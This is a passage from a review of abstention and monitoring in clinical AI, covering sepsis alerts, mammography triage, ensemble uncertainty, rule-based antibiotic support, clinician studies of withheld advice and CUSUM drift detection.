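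None of this isolates the effect of abstention. The main article reports an average of 235 alerts a month but gives no rate of indeterminate results in live use. Boussina and colleagues describe an alert that appears only when the score is high, so a nurse would see nothing for either a low-risk patient or an indeterminate one. Under the definition used here, a system that abstains must notify the user that it is withholding a recommendation, and COMPOSER's alert does not seem to do that.

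### Language models for uncertain cases

Later work on COMPOSER deals with ambiguous patients who pass the first check. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the 0-to-1 risk score into three ranges. The system raises an alert above 0.75 but not below 0.5. Between the two, it passes the case to Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that reads the clinical notes.

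The language model answers yes-or-no questions about individual signs, such as a fever or a positive blood culture, and briefly justifies each answer. It answers each question three times, and the system uses the majority answer. A separate calculator, not the language model, uses these answers to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model has also identified a suspected bacterial infection.

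The team tested the system on past cases, then ran it in shadow mode for six weeks in 2024 on 754 emergency visits in which the score had exceeded 0.5 at least once. In shadow mode it caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as COMPOSER alone, while the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. In the test on past cases, a version that asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis caught 34.4% of sepsis cases, compared with 72.1% for the full system.

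The 58.2% is probably too high because of how the researchers counted errors. They counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first. They would therefore not have counted a false alarm in which it was ranked third, although the nurse would have seen the same alert.

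In the middle range, this system gets a second opinion from other software instead of abstaining. The system in *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) can still abstain. It screens text for signs of depression, using a language model to find passages that bear on recognised symptoms. It then checks that the text supports each finding, and a separate predictor turns the findings into a probability. The system withholds its result when the prediction is too uncertain or the text contains too little evidence about symptoms. On benchmark collections of interviews and social media posts, it had an AUROC of 0.89 and an average calibration error of 0.038, meaning that the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about four percentage points on average. Saidi and Almulla state that benchmark results are not clinical validation.

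Both systems get their probabilities from software outside the language model, so their results don't show whether an assistant's antibiotic recommendations are right nine times in ten when its stated confidence is 90%. A hospital could test this calibration by having reviewers mark a few hundred answers and comparing the stated confidence with the share that were correct. Asking Mixtral the same question three times tests only whether its answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. The sepsis system takes the majority answer even when the three split two to one, although a split would be a natural reason to abstain.

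### Mammograms left without a label

In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites added software from the company Vara. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Its authors include Vara staff.

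Vara's software scores each examination from 0 to 1 for suspicion and applies two thresholds. It tags examinations with very low scores as "normal" in the radiologist's list. Very high scores set off what the company calls a safety net, which shows a warning only if the radiologist reads the examination as unsuspicious. The warning marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. Examinations with scores between the thresholds get no label. Among women whose images at least one radiologist read in Vara's viewer, 59.4% of examinations had the normal tag and 1.5% set off the safety net, leaving about 39% unclassified.

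A radiologist who sees no tag on an examination before reading it can't tell whether the software found it unclear or highly suspicious. This is deliberate, so that the radiologist makes an independent judgement before any warning appears.

The normal tag was rarely found to be wrong. Radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800, compared with one in 160 among all the women screened. That count is a minimum, since cancers that the radiologists also missed would appear only in later years. Radiologists accepted the safety net's warning 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had breast cancer.

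The comparison between women screened with and without the software is much less reliable. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the normal tag in the list before choosing. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest because it could enlarge all four images together and its annotations were easier to display at consensus meetings. This moved women at higher risk of cancer into the control group.

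Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to replace their planned analysis. They ran simulations to find a method that could correct the bias and chose overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability that a radiologist would use Vara's viewer, given which radiologists were reading it and whether it had the normal tag. Examinations about equally likely to be read with or without the viewer then counted most, and those almost certain to be read one way counted little.

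| | Vara's viewer used | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Examinations tagged normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, screening with the software found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. In the raw counts, the women screened with the software had clearly more recalls, so the claim that recalls did not rise depends entirely on the weighting. The weighting seems reasonable and gave similar results when the team varied it in several ways. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

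PRAIM had no group in which the software labelled every examination. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier retrospective study in which referring uncertain examinations to radiologists gave better results than either the software or the radiologists alone. They also used PRAIM's data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, although every examination in the study had a human reader. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower, with 56.7% fewer examinations to read.

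Vara set its thresholds on older data to tag about 60% of examinations as normal, and the actual figure across all 12 sites was 56.7%. Google's mammography software was less consistent with its earlier testing when researchers ran it on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the data differed enough from the earlier test set that the thresholds needed recalibrating. In a system that abstains between two thresholds, a shift in scores could change both how many examinations it labels and how often the labels are wrong.

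### Agreement among several models

In *Continuous noninvasive blood gas estimation in critically ill pediatric patients*, Dong, Xu-Wilson and colleagues (2022) directly compared a model's results with and without abstention, though only on past records of children on ventilators. These children need frequent blood samples to show whether the ventilator is removing enough carbon dioxide. The model estimates the blood's acidity (pH) and carbon dioxide level between samples, using the previous sample and readings from the monitor and ventilator.

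The researchers trained separate versions of the model on different parts of the data and measured how much the versions disagreed about each estimate. The system gave no estimate when disagreement exceeded a limit, which they set so that it would withhold about a quarter of estimates. They then tested the system on 4,030 later samples from 286 other children at the same hospital. The table shows the error that 95% of the estimates did not exceed.

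| | All estimates | After abstention |
|---|---|---|
| pH, all samples | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| pH, samples below 7.3 | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| Carbon dioxide, all samples (mmHg) | 9.67 | 8.72 |
| Carbon dioxide, samples of 60 to 120 (mmHg) | 17.95 | 13.48 |

Dong and colleagues report that abstention improved accuracy by 15%, but the overall gain in these later samples was between 9% and 10%. Withholding a random quarter of the estimates gave no improvement, so disagreement between versions did help identify wrong estimates. The gain was largest, about 25%, in samples with high carbon dioxide. About one in 20 of the remaining estimates in that group was still off by more than 13.48 mmHg, well beyond the 5 mmHg that US standards allow a laboratory machine.

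This method requires control over how the model is trained, but a hospital that buys commercial software usually gets only its answers. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a way to estimate confidence in those answers without access to the software's internal workings. The researchers trained five models to do the same task as a commercial tool that checks scans for bleeding in the brain. Each model reads the same scan as the tool, and the number that agree with the tool is used as a measure of confidence in its answer.

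In an invented example, the commercial tool reports a bleed on 100 scans and is right about 70. All five models agree with it on 65 scans, of which 60 are real bleeds, so an undisputed report is right 92% of the time. At least one model disagrees on the other 35, of which only 10 (29%) are real bleeds. The tool's output is the same in both groups, but the disagreement shows the radiologist which reports to check most carefully.

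As Stanford HAI describes it, the system adds a signal to the tool's answer but still shows the answer. A hospital could use that signal to withhold answers when fewer than a set number of models agree. The brief reports that the method characterised uncertainty well on a large set of scans, but it does not give error rates or the share of cases flagged, or describe a trial in live care. According to the brief, confidence is also only one part of oversight, since poor image quality or faulty input can cause errors too. As with any ensemble, the five models may agree with the tool because they make the same mistake.

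### Abstention by written rule

A system can also abstain without any measure of confidence. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) specifies software for choosing an antibiotic before laboratory tests have identified the bacteria. The software outputs either a class of antibiotic or an explicit statement that it makes no recommendation. The same input always produces the same output.

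The software first checks whether the required information is complete and consistent. Clinical rules then select possible antibiotics, and further rules can exclude them, for example because a drug that acts on fewer kinds of bacteria would be enough. Abstaining counts as the correct output whenever the rules call for it. Each abstention must have one of five causes. The cases in the table are invented.

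| Cause | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Required information is absent or incomplete | Nobody has recorded whether the patient is allergic to penicillin |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The rules cannot assess a risk factor | The patient was recently in a foreign hospital whose resistant bacteria the rules do not cover |
| Conflicting signals | The inputs activate incompatible rules | The allergy list bars penicillins, but the drug chart shows a recent course without a reaction |
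| Explicit exclusion | A rule places the case outside the system's scope | The patient is pregnant, and the rules cover only other adults |
| Conservative ambiguity | Doubt remains although the conditions for a recommendation are met | The symptoms fit two infections that need different drugs |

Abstaining because of a low probability differs from abstaining under a written rule. If a patient's penicillin allergy status is blank, a statistical model might fill the gap with the most common value, no allergy, and recommend penicillin with 93% confidence. A written rule that requires the allergy status would withhold the recommendation and identify the missing fact. A low probability might come from a missing result, a rare disease or two equally likely diagnoses, and the number alone does not distinguish them.

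Written rules cover only problems that someone foresaw. When the drug code for amiodarone changed in Boston, the reminder rule received a valid record that seemed to show a patient who was not taking the drug, so a check for missing inputs would not have caught the error. "Conservative ambiguity" has a related difficulty, because software that calculates no probabilities can detect remaining doubt only if someone has written down what counts as doubt.

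Strict rules could also make the system withhold recommendations much of the time. If the rules require ten items of information and each is independently present in 95% of records, only about 60% of patients will have all ten.

Gárate and colleagues propose testing the software on a fixed set of invented cases, each with its expected output, and mainly measuring how often the software does what its specification requires. This is a sensible way to catch programming errors, and a hospital could repeat the test after every update. But software that follows a medically wrong rule will still pass, and invented cases can't show how often real patients would go without a recommendation. The framework is a specification, with no evidence yet from patient care.

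### What an abstention message should contain

When a system withholds a recommendation, its message should start with the reason, because the right response depends on it. In the first COMPOSER paper, Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged that it was not obvious how clinicians should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggested grouping indeterminate cases by risk score (high or low) and amount of missing data, with a recommended action for each group. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (2024) describes a retrospective model that flags patients for review when both survival and death remain plausible, whereas COMPOSER labels a case indeterminate when neither answer fits. Using a single word such as "uncertain" for both would hide this difference.

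When a system withholds a recommendation because data are missing, it needs to name the data and give the time of the last measurement. A message such as "no lactate result since 02:00" can lead directly to a test, whereas "insufficient data" leaves a nurse to search the chart. The system should also list every reason for withholding at once. If it reports only the first problem it finds, staff might obtain a lactate result and learn an hour later that the patient was never within the system's scope.

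When a system abstains, the next step depends on how dangerous it is to wait. If the blood-gas model can't estimate the carbon dioxide level, clinicians should take a blood sample. The choice is harder for antibiotics. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026), a review of software that predicts which drugs will work, proposes that clinicians respond to an uncertain result by growing the bacteria in the laboratory and testing drugs on them, referring the case to an infectious disease specialist, or starting a broad-spectrum antibiotic where delay could be fatal. Starting a broad-spectrum antibiotic conflicts with the antibiotic framework's aim of avoiding these drugs unless they are justified. If the message gives no next step, worried doctors may choose the broadest drug every time the software abstains, which would undo the restraint built into its rules.

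For the hypothetical sepsis alert, a usable message might read: "No sepsis recommendation is available for this patient because lactate and white cell count are missing. This does not mean the patient is at low risk. The last blood pressure was recorded at 05:40. Assess the patient now and send both tests. The system will try again when the results arrive."

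## What clinicians do when advice is withheld

Most evaluations of abstention do not test the system with clinicians. Researchers take past cases, compare the model's predictions with decisions that people made without it, and calculate how well the two would have done together if the model had answered some cases and people the rest. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method assumes a clinician who is told "no recommendation" decides exactly as they would without the system.

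In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, withholding 200 predictions cut the model's errors from 80 to 30, but clinicians can still make errors on the withheld cases. Suppose they follow every recommendation they see. If they err on 20% of the withheld cases, they add 40 errors, and the total is 70, fewer than the 80 without abstention. If they err on 30%, the total rises to 90. The break-even point is 25%, because the model was wrong on 50 of those 200 patients. A risk–coverage curve leaves out errors on withheld cases, so it cannot show whether abstention reduces a hospital's total errors.

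A simulation would use the clinicians' error rate from cases they handled without the system. If that rate was 20%, the simulation would predict 70 errors, compared with 80 without abstention. But if the abstention message itself raised the rate to 27%, the actual total would be 84.

The break-even point can also differ between groups of patients. In the earlier split of the same 1,000 patients, the model was wrong on 40 of the 170 withheld majority cases (24%) and 10 of the 30 withheld minority cases (33%). If clinicians err on 20% of those majority cases and 40% of those minority cases, total errors fall from 80 to 76, but errors among minority patients rise from 35 to 37.

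### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Each worked through nine written cases online, drawn from a set of 45 based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause this condition, alone or together, and the standard treatments are antibiotics, diuretics to remove fluid, and steroids, respectively. Each case therefore required three separate decisions, and a model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses.

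All the clinicians handled the first three cases without the model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all its scores and 134 to see a version that withheld some of them. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score. Before starting, the second group had to tick a statement that the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

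The rule for withholding predictions used the known diagnoses, which no working system could do. This let the researchers study how clinicians react to a withheld score separately from how well a system chooses what to withhold. The rule withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 11% of those 28 were correct. In the 1,000-patient example, where the rule uses only the model's confidence, 75% of the withheld predictions were correct. The main text describes the diagnosis-based rule as withholding every incorrect prediction, but an appendix gives the accuracy of the other 107 as 91%, so about ten wrong predictions were still shown.

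The results for the 28 affected predictions were as follows.

| | No model | Mostly wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
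| Condition missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and hiding it restored five of them. Unneeded treatments returned to their original level, but missed treatments did not. When a patient needed a treatment, clinicians failed to give it about as often when the model's score was hidden as when it was wrong. A wrong score for such a patient would have pointed to "unlikely", so many clinicians may have read a hidden score as a "no", despite the statement they had ticked. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and add that the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. They note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

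The evidence for undertreatment is weaker than the paper's title implies. The team had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, and withholding advice restored almost all of it. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The title's increase in false negatives is also relative to clinicians working alone, and the unaided cases always came first. Tiredness might therefore have contributed, although missed treatments fell slightly in the later cases for the 107 predictions that everyone saw. In the randomised comparison, which is between the two groups that used the model, the rates of missed treatment were 41% and 42%. The paper does not report a direct test of the difference between 50% and 55% in treatment accuracy.

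Withholding wrong advice helped some clinicians more than others. Among the 78 who had used clinical decision support before, treatment accuracy was 61% when they worked alone, 52% with wrong advice, and 61% when the model withheld that advice. Among the 181 who had not, the figures were 64%, 52% and 55%. Withholding the advice raised accuracy by two points among physicians and 13 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, though wrong advice had also lowered the second group's accuracy more. The study was too small to test these differences, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. If familiarity with decision support explains their better recovery, a hospital that judged abstention by its first month would underestimate its later benefit.

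The study conditions were also very different from those on a ward. Clinicians typically finished all nine cases in about 20 minutes, received a gift card for taking part, and had no patients waiting.

### An experiment with wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues had already found in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) that what people are told about an abstention changes their accuracy. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had abstained on all 80 photographs, but participants did not know this. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both the notice and the prediction.

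The paper gives exact figures for the two conditions without a prediction, and the other two follow from its averages.

| Share of correct answers | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice improved participants' accuracy, but the prediction reduced it. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people look harder by marking a photograph as difficult, but they did not measure how long anyone looked. They have better evidence on why the prediction hurt. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while incorrect ones lowered it by 8.7. The photographs the model got wrong were also hard for people, so participants were close to guessing on them and easy to mislead. Most participants already agreed with the model when it was right, so they had little to gain from seeing its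 prediction.

The experiment made the predictions look somewhat less useful than they would be in practice. The researchers chose photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time, but it was right on 57.7% of all the test photographs on which it abstained. At that rate, the gains and losses from showing the prediction would almost cancel out, leaving a net loss of less than one point.

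A notice of abstention helped participants in Bondi and colleagues' Serengeti experiment, but in Jabbour and colleagues' study it seems to have led clinicians to miss treatments. One possible reason is that Bondi's participants had a single question to answer, so they had no other predictions to compare with the missing one, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw a blank beside one cause and scores beside the others. A sepsis alert also has one question, so its designers might expect fewer missed treatments than Jabbour and colleagues found. But Bondi's participants were members of the public looking for animals in photographs, so their results are weak evidence about nurses, and Bondi and colleagues themselves doubt that the results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, although their results differed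 in other ways.

### Trust in the advice that remains

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser always gave advice to one group, but for the other it answered "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions from the middle four. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the adviser's choice on those.

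People who rated themselves as financially skilled switched 53.3% of the time after experiencing abstention, compared with 38.2% in the group that always got advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this increase to relief from the effort of checking advice against one's own opinion. Everyone else switched 68.1% of the time after experiencing abstention and 73.4% when they always got advice, a difference that could easily be chance.

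Their control group suggests another possible explanation. Instead of abstaining twice, the adviser recommended alternatives to this group even when a participant's own choice was already good. Being contradicted for no reason may have put the self-rated experts off the adviser, in which case abstention helped only by avoiding that irritation. Participants in the abstention group had also read that the adviser gives advice when it is likely to be beneficial. This was untrue of the random abstentions, but it may have raised their opinion of the adviser.

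Jabbour and colleagues provide a little evidence on how clinicians respond to withheld advice. For the 107 predictions that both groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group that had other predictions withheld. Abstention did not seem to discourage clinicians from using the remaining advice, and may have made them slightly more willing to use it. However, they rated cases with a withheld score as a little more difficult than those with wrong advice or none.

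### The extra work

When software withholds a recommendation, it often creates work for someone other than the person who reads the message. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's software to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The software rejected photographs below a quality threshold, which clinics with limited resources could not always meet. Rejected photographs led to extra referrals, which added to the workload of the retinal specialists the software was supposed to relieve. Thailand had about 200 of these specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes.

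Data from screening programmes that don't use AI suggest that most such referrals find nothing urgent. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had ungradable photographs. In a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 799 patients had a full eye examination after an ungradable photograph. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* found that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients.

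When the software rejects an eye photograph as unusable, the clinic can't skip the referral, because the photograph doesn't show that the eye is healthy. It can reduce these referrals by retaking the photograph or having a trained person read it. The number of referrals also depends on the quality threshold, so a hospital should consider both the software's accuracy and the number of available specialists when setting it.

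Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, build a mathematical model of this problem. Software gives each arriving case a risk score and then either decides the case itself or sends it to a human reviewer. The expected cost of a software error rises with the score, and is higher while the software is in a period of drift. A review costs a fixed fee, plus the delay it imposes on the cases that come after it. The best policy sends a case to a reviewer when

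expected cost of a software error ≥ review fee + future cost of making the queue one case longer.

As the queue grows, the right-hand side rises, and the policy sends only riskier cases to reviewers. Drift has two opposing effects. It makes each error more harmful, which favours more reviews, but it also means that more cases will need review soon, which makes each place in the queue more valuable. Wang and Rachev have to assume that the first effect is larger to prove that drift lowers the threshold for review. That assumption is fair when a missed case does far more harm than a delay, but a hospital would need to check it.

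Their most useful result for a hospital is that staff capacity limits how many recommendations the system can withhold. Suppose a ward sees 20 patients an hour, and staff can make six extra assessments an hour. The system withholds four recommendations an hour (20%) in normal periods and ten (50%) during drift. If drift occurs 20% of the time, the average is 5.2 an hour and staff eventually catch up. If it occurs 40% of the time, the average is 6.4 and the backlog keeps growing. No threshold can then keep both the queue and the risk within bounds, and the ward needs more staff or fewer cases. A full suspension would send all 20 patients an hour back to staff.

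Delays can be dangerous even when the average is manageable. In the ward where drift is present 20% of the time, ten hours of drift would leave 40 patients waiting, and the last of them would wait almost seven hours for an assessment. That wait could be fatal for a patient with sepsis, though it would hardly matter for an eye examination.

Wang and Rachev also simulated content moderation on a website and report that their policy cut costs by 55% compared with a fixed threshold. That figure is not credible. The paper gives the five reviewers a combined capacity of 7.5 cases a minute, but at 1.2 cases a minute each, they could handle only six. The fixed threshold also sent them so few cases that they were mostly idle. With the capacity corrected to six, the paper's own costs and a standard queueing formula give a cost of about 23 a minute for a fixed threshold of 0.3. The paper reports 58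 for its fixed threshold and 26 for the policy it calls optimal.

The model also differs from hospital practice in assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians got barely more than half of the withheld treatment decisions right. In the model, the software decides every case it does not send for review, whereas in clinical decision support a clinician decides every case. Raising the threshold for withholding advice on a busy night would mean showing recommendations that the system would withhold on a quiet one. Any guarantee on selective risk that the hospital had calculated for one fixed threshold would then no longer apply.

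### Showing an uncertain prediction or hiding it

A system that is unsure can hide its prediction, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, or show it with a notice that it is uncertain. One argument for hiding it is that wrong advice lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points. People also rely on advice most when they are unsure. In the Serengeti experiment, seeing the model's prediction raised agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when people had low confidence in their answers and by 4.5 when they were confident. If clinicians and software tend to be unsure about the same patients, uncertain predictions will influence clinicians most when they are least reliable. The notice did not solve this, since participants who saw it with the prediction were right about 59% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the notice alone.

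The best argument for showing the prediction is that most of what a real system withholds may be correct. In published results, hiding mostly wrong predictions raised clinicians' treatment accuracy by five points, as did showing mostly correct ones. If hiding a correct prediction loses all the gain from showing it, hiding is better only when fewer than about half of the withheld predictions are correct. This threshold is a rough estimate, and it rises to 60% using clinicians' diagnoses and 63% using the gains and losses from predictions in the Serengeti experiment. In the 1,000-patient example, 75% of the withheld predictions were correct, so on all three estimates the hospital should show them.

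These estimates are crude because the correct and incorrect predictions concerned different patients, and advice may not help as much in hard cases as in easy ones, or may help more. They also count every error equally. Clinicians did better when wrong advice was hidden than when it was shown, but only because they gave fewer unneeded treatments. They missed just as many needed ones. In sepsis, a missed case is usually worse than a needless assessment, so the argument for hiding advice is weaker than it seems from accuracy alone.

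Jabbour and colleagues had no group that saw the doubtful scores with a warning attached, so it is unknown whether a warning would protect clinicians as well as hiding the scores does. Some evidence from other settings suggests that wording matters. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on information searches in which an AI's first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance.

Whether the system should hide an uncertain prediction probably depends on why it is uncertain. If a laboratory has changed its lactate test and the model is misinterpreting the results, the prediction is a poor guide to the patient's condition and the system should hide it. It should do the same for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. But if a well-calibrated model estimates a 40% risk of sepsis for a familiar kind of patient, that number is useful even though it falls between the thresholds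 for advice. Hiding it would leave the nurse with less information, and perhaps with the impression that the risk was low.

Another option is to show the prediction only after the clinician has recorded a decision, as Vara's safety net does for mammograms. The first judgement is then the clinician's own, but this may not protect people who doubt themselves. In the finance experiment, everyone chose before seeing any advice, and those who did not consider themselves skilled still switched to the adviser's choice about 70% of the time. The adviser was never wrong, so the experiment did not test whether they would have resisted a bad recommendation.

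## Detecting that a deployed system has become unreliable

A hospital can detect that a system has become faulty only by counting its errors over many patients and checking whether they are more frequent than its stated confidence implies. A single confident mistake is not evidence of a fault, because even a well-calibrated sepsis alert is wrong in about one in 20 of the recommendations it makes with 95% confidence.

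The hospital needs evidence from outside the model to detect that it has become unreliable. Averaging the confidence scores doesn't help, because the model calculates them from the same data as its predictions. After the change of lactate test described earlier, average confidence could stay at 95% while 15% of the alert's recommendations were wrong. Comparing several models can fail in the same way.

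### What a hospital can measure

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against confirmed outcomes | Days to months later, once somebody has recorded the outcome | Faults confined to a small group of patients |
| Calibration | As late as the outcomes, and it needs more cases | A loss of the ability to rank patients |
| Changes in the input data | Within hours or days | A change in what the same data mean for the patient |
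| Missing data | Within hours | Values that are present but wrong |
| Clinicians' overrides | As soon as clinicians respond | Alerts that never appeared, and wrong advice that clinicians accept |
| Technical faults | Within minutes | Software that runs normally and gives bad advice |

Calibration can look good on average even when the model is wrong for most patients. If the model overstates the risk of 50 patients by ten percentage points and understates the risk of another 50 by the same amount, the predicted and observed totals agree. Comparing the totals within bands of predicted risk is more revealing, but leaves fewer cases in each comparison.

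Input data are available early but are hard to interpret. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out that new batches of reagent and new analysers can shift laboratory results. These shifts can ruin a model's predictions or make no difference. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the relation between such changes and performance highly unpredictable. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. That seems right, since a hospital that treated every change in its patient data as a failure would soon ignore the warnings.

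*Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of overrides among the signals to review, along with IT tickets and unusual processing times. It gives no data on how well these signals detect faults. Overrides are probably best at detecting faults that cause too many alerts. Users in Boston complained about the surplus reminders but not about the missing ones. Overrides also can't reveal wrong advice that clinicians follow, and Jabbour and colleagues found that they follow a good deal of it.

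Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have long relied on user complaints by default. They recommend keeping complaints as a last resort and having a team watch for planned changes, such as software upgrades and new clinical guidelines, before those changes affect the model. Such a team could have updated the amiodarone rule before the drug's code changed, if someone had told the team about the new code. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of expert time and that nobody can foresee every change.

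### A cumulative-sum detector for the sepsis alert

The weekly check of 50 sepsis recommendations produces a result only at the end of the week. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates a running total after every case. Here it is set to detect a rise in the error rate from the normal 5% to 15%.

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. If the recommendation was wrong, add ln 3, about 1.10, because an error is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%.
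3. If it was right, subtract about 0.11. A correct case is slightly less likely at 15% than at 5%, and the logarithm of 0.85/0.95 is −0.11.
4. If the sum falls below zero, set it to zero, so that a long good spell cannot offset later errors.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a limit, in this case 3.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihoods. When the sum reaches 3, the cases since it was last at zero are about 20 times as likely at an error rate of 15% as at 5%. A run of cases might look like this:

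| Next cases | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20 correct | 0 |
| 1 error | 1.10 |
| 6 correct | 0.43 |
| 1 error | 1.53 |
| 4 correct | 1.08 |
| 1 error | 2.18 |
| 2 correct | 1.96 |
| 1 error | 3.06 (alarm) |

Four errors in 16 cases were enough. Three would have been enough if they had fallen within five cases.

At a 15% error rate, the sum rises on average by 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07 per case, so it should take roughly 43 cases to reach 3. The exact average is about 36 cases, because the sum can't go below zero and an early run of correct cases therefore does little to delay the alarm. At a 5% error rate, the sum tends to fall by about 0.05 per case, but a chance cluster of errors will sometimes push it over the limit.

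A higher limit reduces these false alarms and delays the true ones. The figures below are approximate averages that assume independent errors.

| Limit | Cases between false alarms | Weeks between false alarms, at 50 cases a week | Cases needed to detect a 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 520 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 31 | 49 |
| 5 | 4,400 | 87 | 63 |

Raising the CUSUM limit from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and less than doubles the detection delay. The weekly check gives false alarms about as often as a CUSUM with a limit of 3, but it misses about one degraded week in nine.

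Lengthening the window to four weeks makes the check more reliable. If the hospital fails any 200-case window with 18 or more errors, a healthy alert fails only about 1% of the time, and an alert that is degraded throughout the window fails more than 99% of the time. However, a fault could affect patients for a month before anyone looks. A fault that starts halfway through the window is also harder to detect, because the window includes two weeks of normal performance.

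Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rose only to 10%, the CUSUM with a limit of 3 would need about 80 cases to detect the change. Sahiner (2024) studied the trade-off between detection speed, size of change and false alarms using simulations and filtered mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also developed a tool for setting up a CUSUM. As Prathapan describes it, the user chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool calculates the settings and estimates the delay in detecting a change of a given size.

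A single CUSUM for all errors can fail to detect that an alert has stopped working completely. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospitalisations in the Michigan study. An alert that stopped firing would miss every case but still be correct for about 93% of hospitalisations, so a CUSUM designed to detect a 15% error rate would usually stay below its limit. The hospital therefore needs a separate CUSUM for missed sepsis, or at least a daily count of the system's alerts.

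### Counting by cases and by the clock

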